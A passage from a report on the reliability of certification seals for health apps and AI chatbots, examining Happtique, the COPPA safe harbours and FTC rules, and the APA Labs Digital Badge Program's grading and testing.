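The researchers gave the library details of the vulnerabilities in November 2014, ten months after their tests ended. NHS England later told the BBC that it had removed some apps, had insisted that developers update others, and was piloting a more thorough way of endorsing apps. A public health service ran the library, so a wish to please paying customers can't easily explain its failures. Like Energy Star before 2011, the library mostly accepted applicants' claims without checking them.

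### Happtique's first 19 apps

Happtique hoped to create a "good housekeeping seal of approval" for health apps, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Happtique suspends mHealth app certification program*. It published standards for privacy, security and content, and arranged for the testing company Intertek to do the technical tests. Developers' application fees paid for the programme. In late 2013 Happtique announced its first 19 certified apps.

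Happtique suspended the programme less than two weeks later. Harold Smith III, head of the health-software company Monkton Health, had examined two of the apps and found that they stored usernames and passwords as plain text and sent users' data without encryption. Happtique's standards covered data security, so the fault lay in the testing. The company said in a statement that it was "not satisfied" that its testing methods properly evaluated its own standards (MedCity News, *Happtique suspends mhealth app certification program after software developer exposes security shortcomings*).

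Happtique reacted much faster than the NHS library, even though it depended on applicants' fees. The main difference was probably publicity. Huckvale and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities privately and never named the apps, whereas Smith published his findings in a blog post while Happtique was still announcing its launch. Anyone with the right software could also confirm that a password was readable. A critic who publishes one terrible chatbot reply has a weaker case, because the certifier can say it was a rare accident.

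The maker of MyNetDiary, one of the two apps, told MedCity News that it had already fixed the flaws. The app's users benefited, but from a test that nobody had ordered or paid for.

### Children's privacy and the COPPA safe harbours

Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), websites and apps for American children under 13 must tell parents what information they collect and get the parents' consent. The law's "safe harbour" lets private organisations write their own privacy rules and, if the FTC approves the rules, certify companies that follow them. The FTC then treats those companies as complying with the law. This resembles the legal shield in the first version of California's SB 813, and it gives companies a reason to pay for a seal even if parents never notice it.

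*Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018) describes an independent test of these seals. The researchers built a system that ran 5,855 free Android apps for children and recorded what data they sent and where. They also identified 237 apps certified by one of the seven FTC-approved organisations.

| Behaviour | Certified apps | All children's apps in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Sent location or contact details without consent | 10.1% | 4.8% |
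| Sent exact GPS coordinates | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent email addresses | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Sent identifiers to firms whose own terms ban use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |

On these figures, a safe-harbour seal gave parents no reason to trust an app more. The researchers concluded that certified apps were not appreciably better than uncertified ones and might be worse.

The evidence that certified apps were worse depends heavily on TRUSTe, one of the seven certifiers. Of the 24 certified apps that sent location or contact details without consent, ten had TRUSTe's certificate. Without TRUSTe's apps, the rate for certified apps falls from 10.1% to 6.6%, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The 24 apps TRUSTe certified came from only seven companies, so one careless developer could account for several of the failures.

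Apps certified by two other organisations did better than average. The Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) and the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which is best known for age ratings on video games, had certified 109 of the apps between them. Only two of those (1.8%) sent location or contact details without consent. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but the result matches what Edelman found with TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, that certifiers can differ a good deal even when they all charge applicants.

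The study also has limits that affect its results for every certifier. The software pressed buttons at random and rarely got past login screens or parental checks, so it probably missed some violations. Some apps may have had a legal exemption that outsiders couldn't see. Only two of the seven organisations published lists of what they had certified, so the researchers had to search the web for seals and privacy policies that mentioned them.

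The FTC removed a safe-harbour organisation for the first time in 2021, about two decades after the scheme began. The agency had warned Aristotle International that it might not be monitoring its members properly, and found the company's answer inadequate. Aristotle withdrew before the commissioners could vote to revoke its approval. Samuel Levine, then the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the organisations that police them. Nobody could have predicted this case from the 2018 study, because it included only one Aristotle-certified app, which had passed.

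### What the FTC now makes certifiers disclose

Before 2025, safe-harbour organisations sent the FTC a yearly summary of their assessments and a description of any disciplinary action, according to BBB National Programs' *Foghorn Whistle Blows*. BBB National Programs runs CARU, so it was itself subject to these rules. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) also requires certifiers to publish a list of every website and service they have certified. They must tell the FTC which members have left, pass on complaints about violations, and say whether they sell members other services, such as training. Every three years they must describe the technology they use to assess members.

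The FTC also made clear that the yearly assessments must cover data security as well as privacy. One certifier, kidSAFE, objected that this went beyond certifiers' competence and would force them to raise their fees a lot. The FTC disagreed, partly because small companies' systems should be cheaper to review. But kidSAFE's concern about cost was reasonable, since a proper technical test takes more skill than reading a policy.

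Parents still can't see the assessments. One commenter wanted certifiers to publish them, so that parents could make better choices and companies would have a reason to join the strictest programmes. The FTC refused because the assessments may contain confidential information, and because publicity could discourage certifiers from pointing out faults. Certifiers also don't have to tell the FTC about a fault if the company fixed it promptly and wasn't disciplined. The ESRB had warned that companies would avoid the programmes if certifiers had to report every correction.

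This is a reasonable argument for keeping individual reports private, since a safe-harbour organisation might well write blander notes if it expected to see them in a newspaper. The argument is weak when applied to totals. A certifier could report, for example, that it had assessed 80 apps, found serious faults in 30 and refused 5. That would embarrass nobody, and parents would learn a great deal about how strict the certifier was.

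The FTC had also asked for comments on conflicts of interest. One commenter said that certifiers naturally want more members, and another objected to certifiers selling compliance advice to the companies they oversee. CARU said it charged only for the review and didn't require members to buy anything else. The FTC decided that the new reports would let it watch for such problems and added no further rules. It still allows companies to fund their certifiers, which one of its own officials had called a clear conflict four years earlier.

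### How an app earns an APA Labs badge

APA Labs, the unit behind the gold badge at the start of this report, launched its Digital Badge Program in August 2025. The program is the closest existing scheme to a consumer seal for mental-health chatbots. The Organisation for the Review of Care and Health Apps (ORCHA) does most of the assessment. APA Labs has more than 450 criteria in six domains.

| Domain | Examples of what assessors look at |
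|---|---|
| Scene Setters | Purpose, intended users, claims, use of AI |
| Scientific Principles | Studies behind the claims, accuracy of AI output |
| Regulation & Safety | Legal status, clinicians' involvement, emergency contacts |
| Data Protection & Privacy | Consent, users' rights, readability of the policy |
| Technical Security & Stability | Encryption, security tests, recovery from failures |
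| Usability & Accessibility | Reading level, access for disabled users, support |

Within each domain, a product earns bronze, silver or gold. It has to meet 90% of the criteria that apply to it and all of a set of "Fundamental Questions". According to APA Labs, the lowest domain grade becomes the overall grade, so a product with five golds and one bronze should get a bronze badge. This is stricter than averaging the grades and avoids a problem with LEED, where builders can offset a weakness in one area with cheap points in another.

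Under the 90% threshold, a product to which all 450 criteria applied could miss up to about 45 of them, as long as none was a Fundamental Question. For someone who wants a chatbot mainly for support on bad nights, it matters a lot whether good crisis handling is a Fundamental Question or a criterion that a product can miss.

Developers pay APA Labs before the review starts, the safest of the five ways of charging in the earlier table. APA Labs doesn't state on its website how much they pay or whether they pay again each year. The fee also covers monitoring after the badge is awarded, so a yearly charge would be understandable, but it would give APA Labs some reason to keep its members happy. APA Labs belongs to a non-profit and spends any surplus on that organisation's work for psychologists.

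After the payment, an ORCHA evaluator reviews the product and its documents, a second evaluator checks the most important items, and a panel at APA Labs reviews the result. The process takes about 30 days. A product that falls short gets a report on the gaps and one free resubmission, in which assessors look only at the parts that changed. Checking only the changes saves money and is sensible for a privacy policy, but it is riskier for a chatbot, because new instructions that improve its crisis replies might also make it more flattering.

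Developers must give APA Labs ten days' notice before an update goes live, and a big change can put a badge "Under Review". An app with weekly updates would always have at least one notice pending. The rule could also delay an urgent repair, and it doesn't cover changes that the developer doesn't control. Developers who build on other companies' models can't give notice of a change they haven't heard about, and managing director Tanya Carlson said in the interview with Spichak that some of them think they know more about what is "under the hood" than they do.

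Several of the 16 experts who helped write the criteria also work for or advise digital-health companies, according to their biographies on the APA Labs website. People with practical experience of such products are hard to find outside those companies, and APA Labs doesn't describe the experts as judging individual applicants. But their ties to the industry are relevant to how independent the standard is.

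### Whether anyone tests the product

APA Labs gives two accounts of its testing in the June 2026 version of its FAQ. It first writes that assessors "access and test the technology itself", for instance by looking for bugs and checking that the app collects only the data its privacy policy mentions. Further down, it writes that APA Labs "has not independently tested the product" and can't validate the product's claims.

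Both statements could be true if ORCHA's staff do the testing and APA Labs only reviews their results. Carlson supported the first account in Fierce Healthcare's *APA launches resource library for trusted digital mental health tools*, telling the trade publication that the evaluations were "a hands-on process". APA Labs' *Terms of Use* is closer to the second account. It states that the evaluations rely on public data and information from developers, and that neither APA Labs nor ORCHA independently verifies every claim. A cautious reader would assume that someone has tried the app, but that much of the evidence came from the developer.

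For products that use AI, the assessors also consider what the AI does, which risks its design creates, what safeguards the developer has built and who monitors them. They ask for evidence that the model performs well and that the safeguards work. This approach suits chatbots better than anything the NHS library or Happtique did, because it starts from how the AI is used. Carlson told Spichak that a developer using AI in a given way "should expect this risk" and mitigate it.

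The outline on the APA Labs website doesn't mention a minimum number of test conversations or an acceptable failure rate. As calculated earlier, even 300 independent conversations without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100. If assessors hold a few dozen conversations with a chatbot, they may discover that it is bad, but finding no failures wouldn't show that it is safe. None of the six domains explicitly covers manipulation or emotional dependence, though an assessor could consider both under the risks of a particular AI design.

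APA Labs warns on the front page of its library that "even well-evaluated AI can make mistakes in real-world use." It asks users to report harmful or misleading replies from products with a badge. Those reports could be valuable because they come from real conversations, but users will rarely report flattery they enjoyed.

### Grades in the library

APA Labs' library of approved products opened with six entries and had grown by September 2026. The table shows eight products from two of the library's four categories, *Behavioral Health & Wellness* and *Family Health & Digital Monitoring*.

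| Product | Uses AI | Overall badge | Domains with a lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | No | Gold | None stated |
| Calm Health | No | Gold | None stated |
| Kai.ai | Yes | Gold | None stated |
| BrainHQ | No | Silver | Privacy and usability (both bronze) |
| Cora | Yes | Silver | Privacy, science and usability (all bronze) |
| PlaySpace | Yes | Silver | Science (bronze) |
| StarStarter | No | Silver | None stated |
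| BrightCanary | Yes | Bronze | None stated |

If the lowest domain grade sets the overall grade, three of the eight (BrainHQ, Cora and PlaySpace) should have bronze rather than the higher badges they hold. APA Labs may have changed the rule without updating its FAQ, or the descriptions may use the grades loosely. All three discrepancies favour the applicant, though either explanation would be a fairly innocent mistake in a young programme. Someone who read the FAQ and then chose Cora for its silver badge would wrongly assume it had at least silver for privacy.

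Another discrepancy involves BrainHQ, a brain-training app whose website announces that it earned the gold badge, while the library showed silver in both June and September. The library could be wrong, the company could have made a mistake, or APA Labs could have lowered the grade after the announcement. The library's entry for BrainHQ doesn't mention a change of grade. A dated history of each product's grades would clear this up and cost very little.

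An app's grade can depend on who awards it. ORCHA reports that Calm Health earned gold from APA Labs and bronze under ORCHA's own scheme. ORCHA also carried out the assessment for the gold. The two schemes have different criteria, so the grades don't necessarily conflict. But both use the same names for their levels, and a company with a gold and a bronze will naturally advertise the gold.

Parts of the library read like advertising too. The entry for StarStarter, a game meant to reduce anxiety, includes a discount code for a subscription at $4.99 a month. Nothing in the entry suggests that APA Labs earns a commission, and the discount may benefit users. But when a certifier passes on special offers, it is harder for readers to tell its judgement of a product from the product's marketing.

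APA Labs also promises more in its descriptions than in its terms of use. It writes that Kai.ai's results indicate that the chatbot is "safe, clinically credible, and user-friendly". Its terms state that a badge doesn't guarantee safety or efficacy, that developers alone are responsible for complying with the law, and that APA Labs accepts no liability, as far as the law allows, for any loss from using a badge. TRUSTe similarly forbade users to rely on its certifications. A court might not let such a disclaimer defeat a claim for physical injury like Hanberry's, but most disappointed users would have little hope of compensation.

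### A programme that hasn't refused anyone

In July 2026, Carlson told Spichak that the badge was not an endorsement, an accreditation or a certification. She called it a signal that a product was sufficiently in line with APA Labs' criteria. It is still a seal by this report's definition. The distinction is easy to miss, as Spichak's introduction to the interview describes the programme as a way for companies to "earn certification".

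When asked what share of applicants earned a badge, Carlson replied, "I don't believe we've had anyone ultimately not earn a badge." She considered this a success because every company had fixed enough faults to pass. Some companies that had earned silver asked to make further changes before publication to get gold, and APA Labs let them.

The defence is plausible. APA Labs wants to improve products as well as sort them, so its standards aren't necessarily low if every applicant eventually passes. The number of applicants is also small. At least nine products have earned a badge, counting PepperChat, a chatbot listed when the library launched. A strict certifier that refused one applicant in five would still have about a 13% chance of refusing none of its first nine. No refusals after 100 applicants would be much harder to explain without leniency.

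But the arrangement also lets companies control what the public sees. A developer gets a preliminary verdict in private, then decides whether to accept it or improve the product before anything appears in the library. Users never learn that a gold app was first rated bronze, or which faults it had. They also can't tell whether any company gave up after seeing its gap report, since Carlson may not have counted those cases as refusals.

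To tell whether apps improved or the assessment was lenient, APA Labs would need to measure the same product before and after the repairs. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 12 of 100 test conversations about suicide when its developer applies. After the developer makes changes, someone who hasn't seen the gap report holds 100 new conversations. If the chatbot now mishandles 2, the programme probably helped. If it mishandles 11, the developer may have fixed only the examples in the report or just rewritten some documents.

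AI models keep improving anyway, so the badge wouldn't explain all of even a fall from 12 failures to 2. APA Labs could run the same tests on similar chatbots whose developers hadn't applied. If those chatbots' failures fell from 12 to 6 over the same months, the programme could account for about 4 of the 10 failures that disappeared. Developers who apply may be more careful to begin with, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it would be far more informative than a pass rate.

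Companies see commercial value in the badge. Carlson told Spichak that founders ask whether their competitors have one and whether they can be the first in their category. Kai.ai announced its badge in a press release, *Kai Earns Gold APA Labs Digital Badge for Conversational AI Mental Health* (2026), which describes the chatbot as a platform for health-care organisations. An informative seal could attract the same interest, because developers of sound apps also want to stand out. It would be more reassuring if some developers of weak apps had applied for the badge and failed.

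### Other seals for apps and AI

The next table compares APA Labs' badge with six other marks that a buyer of AI products might see. A question mark means the point is unconfirmed, though the certifier may well publish it somewhere.

| Mark | Who pays | What it covers | Refusals published | Revocations | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA Labs badge | Developer | A mental-health product | None so far, according to its director | ? | No guarantee of safety or efficacy |
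| App Defense Alliance | ? | A mobile app's security | ? | ? | ? |
| Swiss Digital Trust Label | ? | A digital service, on 35 criteria | ? | ? | ? |
| TrustArc's Responsible AI certification | Applicant | A company's AI and data practices | ? | ? | ? |
| UL's mark for AI marketing claims | Applicant | A particular claim about a product | ? | ? | ? |
| IEEE's medical-app registry | ? | Medical apps | ? | ? | ? |
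| AIQA seal | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

A buyer could best judge how strict a certifier is from its refusals and revocations. The only confirmed entry in those two columns comes from an interview answer that Carlson qualified with "I don't believe".

The Swiss label is mainly for consumers. APA Labs addresses patients but also clinicians, health systems and insurers, who may read the full library entry instead of glancing at a badge. TrustArc's certification is more useful to a business choosing a supplier, because it covers how a company manages AI rather than how a chatbot answers. Consumers or businesses can see UL's mark, depending on who buys the product, and it supports only the claim that UL checked. Doctors and patients are the obvious audience for IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards. It isn't clear whom the AIQA seal is for.

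The App Defense Alliance, backed by Google, Meta and Microsoft, has the most powerful supporters. In May 2026 it opened a public directory with 45 certified mobile apps, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026). Developers, app platforms and users can check there whether an app is certified. With so few apps listed, users can learn almost nothing from an app's absence. That could change quickly if Google required certification for its app store.

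The Alliance's certificate covers security, which a tester can check far more reliably than a chatbot's conversation. The Alliance wants to extend its work to AI, but for now an AI companion could encrypt every message, earn the certificate and still pressure a lonely user to keep paying.
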